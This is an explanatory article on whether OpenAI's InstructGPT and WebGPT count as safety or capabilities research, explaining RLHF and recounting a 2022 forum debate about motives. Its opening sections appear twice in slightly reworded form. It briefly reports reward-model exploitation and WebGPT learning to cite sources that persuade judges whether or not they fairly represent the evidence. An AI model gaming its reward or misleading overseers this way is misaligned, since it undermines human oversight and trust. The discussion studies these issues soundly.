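# Safety work or capabilities work: how machine-learning projects are classified and how safety staff are counted

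## The two labels and the two disputed projects

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often sort technical projects into two kinds, safety work and capabilities research. *Safety work*, the broadest label, is meant to reduce harm from AI systems. It includes preventing misuse, policy research, and technical research on the systems themselves. *Alignment research* is the part of safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. *Capabilities research* makes AI systems able to do more tasks, or to do them better or more cheaply.

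One project can count as safety work, alignment research and capabilities research at once, because the first two are defined by their aim and the third by its result. This happens easily with language models (programs that produce text, trained on large amounts of it), since a model that ignores a request fails its user and is also not much use. Two projects from the company OpenAI became the standard examples. WebGPT, from December 2021, is a language model that answers questions by searching the web and citing what it finds. InstructGPT, from early 2022, is a language model trained to do what its users ask. By August 2022 researchers were arguing in public about the motives behind the two projects and whether they did more harm than good. Both models are long obsolete, but as freeCodeCamp notes, the techniques of InstructGPT became a core part of ChatGPT and GPT-4. As of 2026, training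 on human preferences and searching the web with citations are routine in commercial chatbots.

The choice of label has practical consequences. Some people go into AI to lower the risk from it, and would turn down a job they considered capabilities research. A funder with money set aside for safety has to decide which projects qualify. A laboratory's reputation improves if outsiders believe that a good share of its research is safety work, so it has a reason to use the label generously. Anyone who counts the people working on AI safety has to decide whether to include the team that trains a commercial model to follow instructions. Safety teams were small in the early 2020s, so that decision could change the total considerably.

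### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Both projects start from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet, which is a different task from helping somebody. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because many web pages list questions one after another.

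People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on these judgements. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on models that summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, applied it to nearly everything that OpenAI's customers typed in.

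First, contractors receive a prompt, the text that a user sends to the model, and write the answer they think the model should have given. The researchers then train GPT-3 further to imitate these demonstrations. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the starting model for the later steps.

Next, the model produces several answers to one prompt, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. For InstructGPT, each ranking covered four to nine answers, so a single ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons.

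The comparisons serve to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. It is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Training minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. If two answers have the same score, the model is predicting a coin toss. If one scores a point higher, the model is predicting that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. For InstructGPT the reward model picked the winner in 72.4% of comparisons by the contractors whose data it had trained on, and in 69.6% of comparisons by contractors it had never seen. That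 may sound poor, but two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this goes wrong after a while. The reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and hard enough training against it will turn up answers that score well and that people do not like. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

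$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to it. If the two are equal, the penalty is zero. Averaged over answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so researchers call this a "KL penalty". The coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. At the value used for InstructGPT, 0.02, an answer of a hundred tokens loses one point of reward if each of its tokens has become about 1.65 times as likely as it was at the start. Ouyang and colleagues tried other values and found that human ratings of the answers were poor both with no penalty and with a penalty a hundred times larger than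 InstructGPT's.

The goal of the training depends on the instructions that the contractors receive, not on these steps. A developer could use the same steps to make a model funnier.

### InstructGPT: the data and what "aligned" meant

OpenAI's Alignment team ran the project. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how well they could spot sensitive or potentially harmful text. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier version of the model in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. The contractors also wrote prompts, especially at the beginning, because customers of plain GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. The team used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with rankings, and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, which needs no human answers. More than 96% of the text was English.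 Nearly half of the customers' requests were for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and much of the rest was for brainstorming or answers to questions.

Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it acts as the user intends, and they break this down into being helpful, honest and harmless, a scheme from earlier work by Amanda Askell and others. These aims can conflict, for example when a user asks for something dangerous. The contractors' instructions put helpfulness to the user first when they were producing InstructGPT's training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. The researchers explain that the evaluation order reflects what they really care about, and that they postponed the design decisions involved in training a model to refuse requests.

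### InstructGPT: results

The team trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. In the best-known result, the contractors preferred the answers of the smallest one to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model of the same size, in 85% of comparisons. Part of that gap came from how GPT-3 was prompted. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for an introductory text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. With the better of their texts added before every GPT-3 prompt, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

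A separate group who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors who had, which suggests that the contractors were not just rewarding their own taste. The team also repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change much. Customers had written the original test prompts for an earlier version of InstructGPT, so those prompts might have favoured it.

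This is a gain in both usefulness and behaviour, and the two can't be separated in the figures because the contractors gave one overall verdict on each answer, under instructions that put truth and harmlessness ahead of help. The more detailed ratings give only a hint of how much each contributed. Sexual or violent content, denigration of a group and similar faults were so rare in the customers' prompts that the team found no significant difference between the models on them.

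## The two labels and the two disputed projects

People who work on artificial intelligence often sort technical projects into safety work and capabilities research. *Safety work* is meant to reduce harm from AI systems. It includes preventing misuse, policy research, and technical research on the systems themselves. *Alignment research* is the part of safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. *Capabilities research* makes AI systems able to do more tasks, or to do them better or more cheaply.

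Safety work and alignment research are defined by their aim and capabilities research by its result, so one project can meet all three definitions. This happens easily with language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text), because getting a model to follow its user's requests also makes it more useful. Two projects from the company OpenAI became the standard examples. WebGPT, from December 2021, is a language model that answers questions by searching the web and citing what it finds. InstructGPT, from early 2022, is a language model trained to do what its users ask. By August 2022 researchers were arguing in public about the motives behind the two projects and whether they did more harm than good. Both models are long obsolete, but InstructGPT's techniques became a core part of ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to freeCodeCamp. As of 2026, commercial chatbots are routinely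 trained on human preferences and routinely search the web and cite sources.

The choice of label has practical consequences. Some people go into AI to reduce its risks and would turn down a job they consider capabilities research. A funder with money set aside for safety has to decide which projects qualify. A laboratory's reputation improves if outsiders believe that much of its research is safety work, which gives it a reason to use the label generously. Anyone counting AI safety staff has to decide whether to include the team that trains a commercial model to follow instructions, and where safety teams are small, that decision can change the total considerably.

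### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Both projects start from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text, which is a different task from helping somebody. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because questions follow one another on many web pages.

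People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements to train a model. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on models that summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, applied it to the whole range of requests that OpenAI's customers typed in.

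First, contractors receive a prompt, the text that a user sends to the model, and write the answer they think the model should give. The researchers then train GPT-3 further on these demonstrations so that it imitates them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the starting model for the rest of the work.

Next, the model produces several answers to one prompt, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Each pair of answers in a ranking counts as one comparison, so ranking four answers yields 6 comparisons and ranking nine yields 36.

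The comparisons serve to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. It is a language model with a new last layer, so that it takes in a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Training minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores amount to a prediction of a coin toss. A lead of one point amounts to a prediction that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, reward models picked the winner in 72.4% of comparisons by contractors whose data had gone into their training, and in 69.6% of comparisons by other contractors. That may sound poor, but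 two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without a brake this goes wrong. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and hard enough training against it will turn up answers that score well and that people do not like. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

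$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the starting model. If the two are equal, the penalty is zero. Averaged over answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so researchers call the penalty a "KL penalty". The coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. At the InstructGPT value of 0.02, an answer of a hundred tokens loses one point of reward if each token has become about 1.65 times as likely as it was at the start. Ouyang and colleagues tried other values, and human ratings of the answers were poor both with no penalty and with a penalty a hundred times larger.

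What the model learns to do depends on the instructions that the contractors receive, and a developer could use the same steps to make a model funnier.

### InstructGPT: the data and the meaning of "aligned"

OpenAI's Alignment team ran the project. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after testing how well they could spot sensitive or potentially harmful text. Most of the prompts came from customers trying an earlier version of the model in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. The contractors also wrote prompts, especially at the beginning, because customers of plain GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. About 13,000 prompts had demonstrations, 33,000 had rankings, and 31,000 were used for reinforcement learning, which needs no human answers. More than 96% of the text was English. Nearly half of the customers' requests were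 for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement.

Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it acts as the user intends, which they break down into being helpful, honest and harmless, following earlier work by Amanda Askell and others. These aims can conflict, for example when a user asks for something dangerous. When contractors produced training data for InstructGPT, their instructions put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. The researchers explain that the later order reflects what they really care about, and that using it in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

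### InstructGPT: what changed

The team trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. In the best-known result, the contractors preferred the smallest model's answers to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Part of that gap came from how GPT-3 was prompted. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for an introductory text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. With the best one in front of every GPT-3 prompt, the contractors preferred InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons.

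The team checked for two possible biases in these figures. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original group, who had supplied it and might have been rewarding their own taste. The test prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for an earlier version of it, but the results changed little when the team used prompts customers had written for GPT-3.

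This gain is partly in usefulness and partly in behaviour. The figures can't be used to separate the two, because the contractors gave one overall judgement of each answer under instructions that covered help, truth and harm together. Most of the gain was probably in usefulness, since sexual or violent content, denigration of a group and similar faults were so rare in answers to the customers' prompts that the team found no significant difference between the models on them.

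The contractors also rated particular features of the answers. InstructGPT more often kept to explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs or less, and less often missed the task altogether. A customer would call that more useful, and Ouyang and colleagues also take it as a sign that the model is easier to control, which is part of good behaviour. On tasks where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, such as a summary, GPT-3 made something up in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. A summary with nothing invented is both better and more honest.

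The evidence that InstructGPT is more truthful about the world is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. The model was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in the results, which rest on human ratings, they call the improvements "small but significant". With one way of wording the questions, the largest model's automatic score rose from 25% to 69%. The acknowledgements thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains, so the more cautious description is more reliable. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did not improve. It was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though the contractors preferred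 its answers to those of the full GPT-3.

One change from GPT-3 to InstructGPT on TruthfulQA was in behaviour alone. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state falsehoods confidently.

To measure toxicity (rude or hateful text), the team had the models complete sentence openings from a public collection, many of which were already offensive. When told to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic completions than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it had no advantage. When the models were told to be as biased and offensive as possible, the largest InstructGPT model had an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, including bad ones. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps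 the greatest limitation of their models is that, in most cases, they do what the user says even if it could lead to real harm. InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

The model also followed instructions in French and other languages, and answered questions about computer code, although both were rare in its training data. The researchers showed this with a handful of examples, using prompts they chose by hand, and did not measure the effect. GPT-3 could do these things too, with more careful prompting. The result excited the researchers because people cannot supervise a model on every task it will perform, so it matters whether good behaviour carries over to unsupervised tasks. The same ability also makes the model more useful to customers who write in French.

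### The alignment tax

RLHF also made InstructGPT worse at first than GPT-3, the model it came from, on several standard tests of language ability. Ouyang and colleagues call this an *alignment tax*, an added disadvantage of aligning a model, in this case lost performance. They worry that if the aligned model is worse at things people care about, people will keep using the unaligned one.

Their remedy was to keep some of GPT-3's original training going during the reinforcement learning. Alongside the reward, the training objective gained a second term,

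$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining data}}\left[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

with $\gamma$ set at 27.8. The effect is that the model continues to practise the prediction of internet text while the reward model is changing its manners. Strengthening the KL penalty would have been simpler, and the team tried it on the smallest model, but even a hundredfold increase did not bring the lost performance back.

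Ouyang and colleagues report these scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four of the tests. "With examples" means the prompt contained a few solved cases, and "without" means it contained none. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
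| | without | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (passage questions that need counting or arithmetic) | with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| | without | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| | without | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English translation | with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| | without | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Mixing in the old data worked well on some tests, and on HellaSwag it left the model ahead of GPT-3. The researchers report "minimal performance regressions" in their abstract. That is fair for the results when the prompts included examples, but it understates the loss on DROP without examples, where the final model lost nearly half of GPT-3's score. These results concern only usefulness. Mixing in the old data made little difference to which answers the contractors preferred.

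### What InstructGPT cost, and what its makers claimed for it

Aligning the model took far less computation than building it. GPT-3's training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each of which is the work done in a day by a computer that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. For the largest InstructGPT, fine-tuning on the demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, or about 1.6% of GPT-3's total. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF did more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. They also conclude that spending on aligning existing models was, at the time, more cost-effective than spending on training larger ones, at least for the tasks of OpenAI's customers.

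The team's leaders, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, interpreted this in the public announcement, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). They suggest that RLHF "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by careful prompting. They argue that training with less than 2% of the original compute and data can teach the model little that is new. They add that this was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product. In January 2022, InstructGPT models trained by a slightly different method from the one in the paper became the default on OpenAI's paid service.

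Ouyang and colleagues place the project within a longer programme to align AI systems with human intentions, including systems that do not exist yet. They improve the alignment of present models step by step to learn what works. They concede that this work does not encounter the problems peculiar to systems more capable than people, but note that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning such systems. They also acknowledge that the model reflects the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States or South-East Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from customers admitted from a waiting list. They warn that a model which follows intentions better is easier to misuse, for instance to write convincing misinformation.

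Outsiders saw the commercial side immediately. The blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, written shortly after the publication, predicted that the work would be a big deal. It said that beyond "the obvious alignment angle", the work should interest "even purely capabilities focused folks" because of the results it got from a model a hundredth of the size.

### WebGPT: a language model with a browser

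WebGPT came out a few months before InstructGPT, and several researchers worked on both. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) set out to have a model answer open-ended questions in about a paragraph, like those people post on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). GPT-3 could write such answers fluently, but it tended to invent facts, and readers could not easily check its answers.

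The team built a text-only web browser. At each step the model receives a summary containing the question, the part of the page in view and a record of its past actions. It must reply with one of a short list of commands. It can search Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, or quote a passage, which the browser stores with the page's title and address. The program carries out the command and presents a new summary, which is the model's only memory of its earlier steps. Browsing ends when the model gives the stop command or reaches a limit on actions or on the length of its quotations. The model then writes its answer from the question and the stored passages. To prevent copying, the team removed links to Reddit and Quora from the search results and blocked pages that shared a run of ten words with the question.

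Plain GPT-3 could not operate this browser because it had not learned the commands. Contractors answered questions in a graphical version of the same browser while the system recorded each action, and the model learned the commands by imitating these demonstrations. This new ability is the clearest example of a gain in usefulness in the two projects.

The contractors then compared pairs of model-written answers. The team collected about 6,200 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, and 21,500 comparisons, which took about 10 minutes each, or roughly 5,000 hours of work in total. Well over 90% of the demonstrations, and of the comparisons, concerned questions from ELI5.

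The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, as in InstructGPT, but the best version of WebGPT did not go through reinforcement learning. It used this human feedback to select answers, not to change the model that wrote them. The model trained on the demonstrations answered each question 64 times, and the system kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. People preferred answers chosen by this simpler method to single answers from the same model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods brought little further benefit.

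### References as a help to the judges

WebGPT interests alignment researchers largely because of how contractors judged its answers. Checking a claim about chemistry from scratch takes expertise and time, and honest judges may disagree. Checking whether a quoted passage supports the claim is much easier, so Nakano and colleagues made the model collect references and did not require the contractors to do their own research. The contractors were told to check whether each claim was supported by a trustworthy source or was common knowledge. In their overall verdict, they were told to give unsupported claims the most weight, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question. Only that verdict was used in training, so in WebGPT too, a single number combines accuracy and usefulness.

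Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. References are a simple example. They improve supervision of the model and also make it more useful to ordinary users, who can follow up the sources.

The team saw early that training on these verdicts rewards the model for references that a judge will find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. WebGPT already showed signs of this, since it usually accepted the assumptions in a question. In its summary of the project, OpenAI expects that citations will no longer be enough for a sufficiently capable model. It hopes the remedy will be debate, in which models find evidence for and against a claim and a person decides between them.

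### WebGPT: what changed

On new questions from ELI5, contractors preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. A model trained only to imitate the demonstrators would not be expected to exceed 50%, so Nakano and colleagues attribute the difference to human feedback. Contractors preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. An earlier system by other researchers scored 23% on that comparison, though it used far less computing power.

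The larger number, from the comparison with Reddit, is less reliable, as the team itself explains. They removed WebGPT's references and brought in new contractors with minimal instructions, who had a harder time checking facts. The two kinds of answer also differed in style, so the judges could often have told which was which. Many questions on the forum also get only a few careless replies. The comparison with the demonstrators has none of these problems. Both figures mainly show a more useful model, and factual accuracy is one part of that usefulness. On familiar kinds of question, WebGPT was about as accurate as the people it had learned from.

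TruthfulQA measures behaviour more directly. The best WebGPT model gave true answers to 75% of the questions, and answers both true and informative to 54%. That was better than GPT-3 at any size and worse than people. The second figure matters more, because a model can be truthful by declining to answer. GPT-3, under a prompt that encouraged caution, replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, whereas WebGPT nearly always tried to answer. Larger WebGPT models gave more answers that were both true and informative, which was not the case for GPT-3. Such answers count as evidence of both safety and capabilities. The comparison is inexact because people graded WebGPT and an automatic method graded GPT-3. About 3% of WebGPT's answers were accidentally empty, and the scoring treated these as true but uninformative.

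On TruthfulQA, WebGPT still sometimes quoted highly unreliable sites, and one of its answers was that a wish can come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues point out that citations make such answers look more authoritative than they are, so people may rely on WebGPT too much even though it is wrong less often than GPT-3. They also considered the danger of letting a model send requests to the live web during training. They judged it very low because WebGPT could only search and follow links and could not fill in forms or edit pages, but they wanted the burden of proof for giving a model such access to rise with its capabilities.

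## Classifying a project by its researchers' purpose

InstructGPT and WebGPT both made models more useful and better behaved, so their results do not show whether they were safety or capabilities work. Many people instead classify a project by its purpose. They call it safety work if its researchers aimed to reduce the risk from AI, and capabilities research if they aimed to make a more capable model.

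Classifying projects by their researchers' purpose is appealing because nobody knows at the start what research will lead to, and much of it leads nowhere. A trial of a cancer drug that turns out not to work is still cancer research, and a failed attempt to make models more honest can likewise be safety work. A funder or job applicant who has to decide before there are any results has little to go on except the researchers' plans and reasons.

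### Habryka's charge and Hilton's answer

In August 2022 Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI employee who had led the WebGPT project, wrote a post to correct what he saw as misconceptions about the company. He published it on LessWrong, a web forum where many regulars worry about AI risk. He listed InstructGPT and WebGPT among OpenAI's recent alignment research, and counted the people on such projects as alignment researchers.

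Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, disagreed and said he would have called most of the work on Hilton's list capabilities research. He granted that InstructGPT offered some lessons for safety, but he saw no obvious relevance to safety in WebGPT, which he thought was one of the most harmful projects OpenAI had worked on. He thought it "somewhat clear" that people worked on both primarily for capabilities reasons, and not because of existential risk (the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects).

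That contrast leaves out people who want to reduce other harms, such as a chatbot inventing medical advice, whether or not they ever think about extinction. If safety work covers all harm from AI, the projects could qualify even if Habryka is right that existential risk was not the main motive. Much of the argument that followed was about the narrower category of work against existential risk.

Hilton answered that his own motivation for WebGPT had been to explore ideas for scalable oversight and truthfulness. He had explained this reasoning months earlier in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022). LMs are language models, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can.

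### Hilton's reasons for building WebGPT

Hilton defines a warm-up as a practical research goal that resembles aligning AGI in many ways, that researchers could plausibly reach within a few years, and that leads to useful projects along the way. His proposed warm-up is to build a language model that is as useful as the best systems of its time for a wide range of tasks and that rarely states a *negligent falsehood*. He defines this as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where the model should have been able to tell.

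Hilton uses the word "negligent" to separate alignment from capabilities. If a model gets an obscure date wrong because the right one never appeared in its training text, it lacks the knowledge, and a more capable model would do better. If it repeats a popular myth even though its training text contained the correction many times, it could have given the true answer, and Hilton counts the error as a clear failure of alignment. He admits that it is harder to tell whether a falsehood is negligent than whether a statement is false, and he proposes to work on any falsehood that is plausibly negligent.

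Truthful models resemble aligned AGI partly in what people would demand of them. An aligned AGI would have to compete with other systems, and even one sufficiently bad failure could be unacceptable. Truthful models face milder versions of these demands. The most important resemblance for WebGPT is in how the models are supervised. Training a model to win people's approval will make it more truthful for a while, but Hilton already saw signs that this method was starting to fail in WebGPT. He expected that human judges would eventually need help from AI, and that work on truthfulness would give people a practical reason to develop methods of scalable oversight.

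He also sketched a target for the next few years, a text assistant that expresses uncertainty when it might be wrong. In ordinary use, 99.9% of the claims it makes without a hedge should be free of negligent falsehood. Nine out of ten AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should be unable to get a negligent falsehood out of it in ten messages. He called the numbers indicative. He thought WebGPT's methods, combined with debate and training on inputs chosen to make the model fail, could meet this target with future models without any fundamental insight.

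Hilton knew that this work was close to capabilities research. More truthful models are commercially valuable, so the work might attract investment in larger models, but someone else might do something similar anyway. He did not think either point was decisive, though he wanted particular caution about what to publish and deploy. He thought some of the effort could go into capabilities that improve truthfulness, as long as they did not become the main focus. His example was the browser, which made WebGPT's references possible. In effect, he was applying the purpose test to each part of the project.

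One of Hilton's arguments doesn't depend on anyone's account of their own motives. He wrote that a version of WebGPT aimed purely at capabilities would not have focused nearly as much on human feedback. Outsiders can compare a project's design with what people with a different aim would have done. WebGPT relied heavily on contractors who checked claims against sources, which fits the purpose Hilton describes. That would also fit a company's plan to sell a reliable search assistant, so it is better evidence against the idea that the team simply wanted an impressive demonstration than against a commercial motive.

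### Motive, effect and poor priorities

Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, objected to Habryka's comment for a different reason. Habryka had claimed that the people who worked on InstructGPT were after capabilities, and Nanda thought this assumed a deep insight into their intentions. He called the claim uncharitable and hostile. Several of the InstructGPT authors obviously cared a lot about safety, he said, including, he believed, the first two, Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu. He thought it would be reasonable to make the weaker claims that InstructGPT's net effect was to boost capabilities, or that anyone worried about existential risk was making a mistake by working on it. His own tentative view was that the project had been mildly good for the world, largely because it got more people to invest in doing RLHF well.

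Nanda's distinction matters for funding decisions. If a researcher spends two years on InstructGPT to lower the risk of extinction, the work passes the purpose test, even if another project would have lowered the risk ten times as much. A funder with money for only one of the two should still turn down the InstructGPT work, and can do so without accusing anybody of insincerity.

The team's published account of its aims does not settle what its purpose was. In their abstract, Ouyang and colleagues present the work as a remedy for untruthful, toxic or unhelpful model outputs. Untruthful or toxic outputs can do harm, and unhelpful ones make for a poor product, so a team with either motive, or both, could have written that description. Researchers also write abstracts to persuade reviewers. Testimony from people who know the researchers, such as Nanda's, is probably better evidence, but it is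 hard for strangers to check, and friends tend to judge each other's motives generously.

### Researchers and the people who fund them

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, asked whose purpose Habryka was talking about. Habryka answered that he meant OpenAI leadership's reason for funding InstructGPT. He thought the project's main purpose was to make OpenAI's paid service more useful to customers, which straightforwardly brings in money. He added that the quantity the training maximised had little to do with corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off.

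This claim is much easier to defend than the original one, and it is compatible with everything Hilton and Nanda said. A project in a company needs people who want to do it and managers who agree to pay for it, and the two groups may have different reasons. Hilton's description of OpenAI allows for this difference. He wrote that researchers largely chose the particular research directions while the leadership controlled staff and resources, and that the company deployed models to earn revenue as well as to learn about safety.

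InstructGPT can therefore be alignment research for the team and product development for the company. The company made it the default on its paid service, which shows that the company found it commercially useful but is weaker evidence of why anyone approved the project. Somebody thinking of joining the team would mainly want to know what the researchers are trying to do, but predicting whether the work will continue once it stops helping sales requires knowing why managers fund it.

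A later commenter on the forum thought the two sets of reasons were connected and put more of the blame on the researchers. He argued that Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and their colleagues had started the research on human feedback in 2016 or 2017 and had turned to language models because they expected the method to work well there, which made its use in products almost inevitable. On this view, researchers are responsible for the uses their managers will predictably find for their work, whatever the researchers intended. That may be a fair moral judgement, but it is about foresight, and a person can fail to foresee how their work will be used without having had the wrong purpose.

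### Wentworth's stricter test

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had made a harsher accusation in the same discussion. He guessed that many of OpenAI's supposed alignment researchers were doing capabilities research and paying lip service to alignment. He wrote that all the work on RLHF was basically capabilities work under an alignment label.

Christiano replied that it was wrong and unhelpful to call work you disagree with lip service. He had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and was a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, so he was partly defending himself. Plenty of machine-learning researchers, he pointed out, believe that they are doing real work on alignment and that Wentworth's research is useless, and they could make the same accusation against him. (Plenty of people thought Christiano's work was useless too, he added.)

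Wentworth answered that he did not use the phrase for everything he disagreed with. He thought Christiano had been on the wrong track two years earlier but had clearly been trying to solve alignment. He reserved the accusation for work that was not even meant to solve a problem that could kill everyone. He said he would withdraw it if somebody on the team that worked on RLHF had believed that humanity had a decent chance of going extinct from AI, though not necessarily a large one, had honestly thought that developing and popularising RLHF lowered that chance, and had chosen the work for that reason. He would then merely think their strategy was stupid, as alignment researchers often think of each other's.

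He suspected instead that the researchers had seen a chance to do exciting, prestigious and well-paid machine learning loosely connected to alignment, and had taken it without asking whether it would make extinction less likely. He also suspected that they had later made up a story about how it helped, as people do all the time.

An accusation of this kind is hard to refute, because a person who has rationalised a choice will sincerely report good motives. Another participant raised this with Wentworth and asked what Hilton would have to say for it to count against the accusation. Wentworth answered that Hilton's comment left open whether the team had actually considered if the project would, on balance, lower the chance of extinction, and whether they could plausibly have decided it would not and so not done the project.

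Wentworth's questions are better than "what was your motive?" because they concern a decision rather than a state of mind. If a team discussed whether to go ahead, somebody should remember it. The questions are also very demanding, since hardly any scientists consider how each project will affect human survival before they start. A researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks out of curiosity would fail, and so would most people who work on preventing fraud or harassment with AI, although many of them do useful safety work. The questions identify people who were deliberately working to prevent extinction, which is a small part of what "safety" covers.

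He later added that anyone doing real alignment work must also have some idea of what the world would look like if gradual trial and error failed to align AI. RLHF reduces the chance of extinction, he argued, only if it helps in a world where people would otherwise die. Those who find RLHF useful mostly expect that engineers can align AI by trial and error, but if they can, humanity would probably have survived without RLHF, because people are good at trial and error. In his view, the dangerous worlds are the ones where trial and error fails, usually because nobody can see the problem in time.

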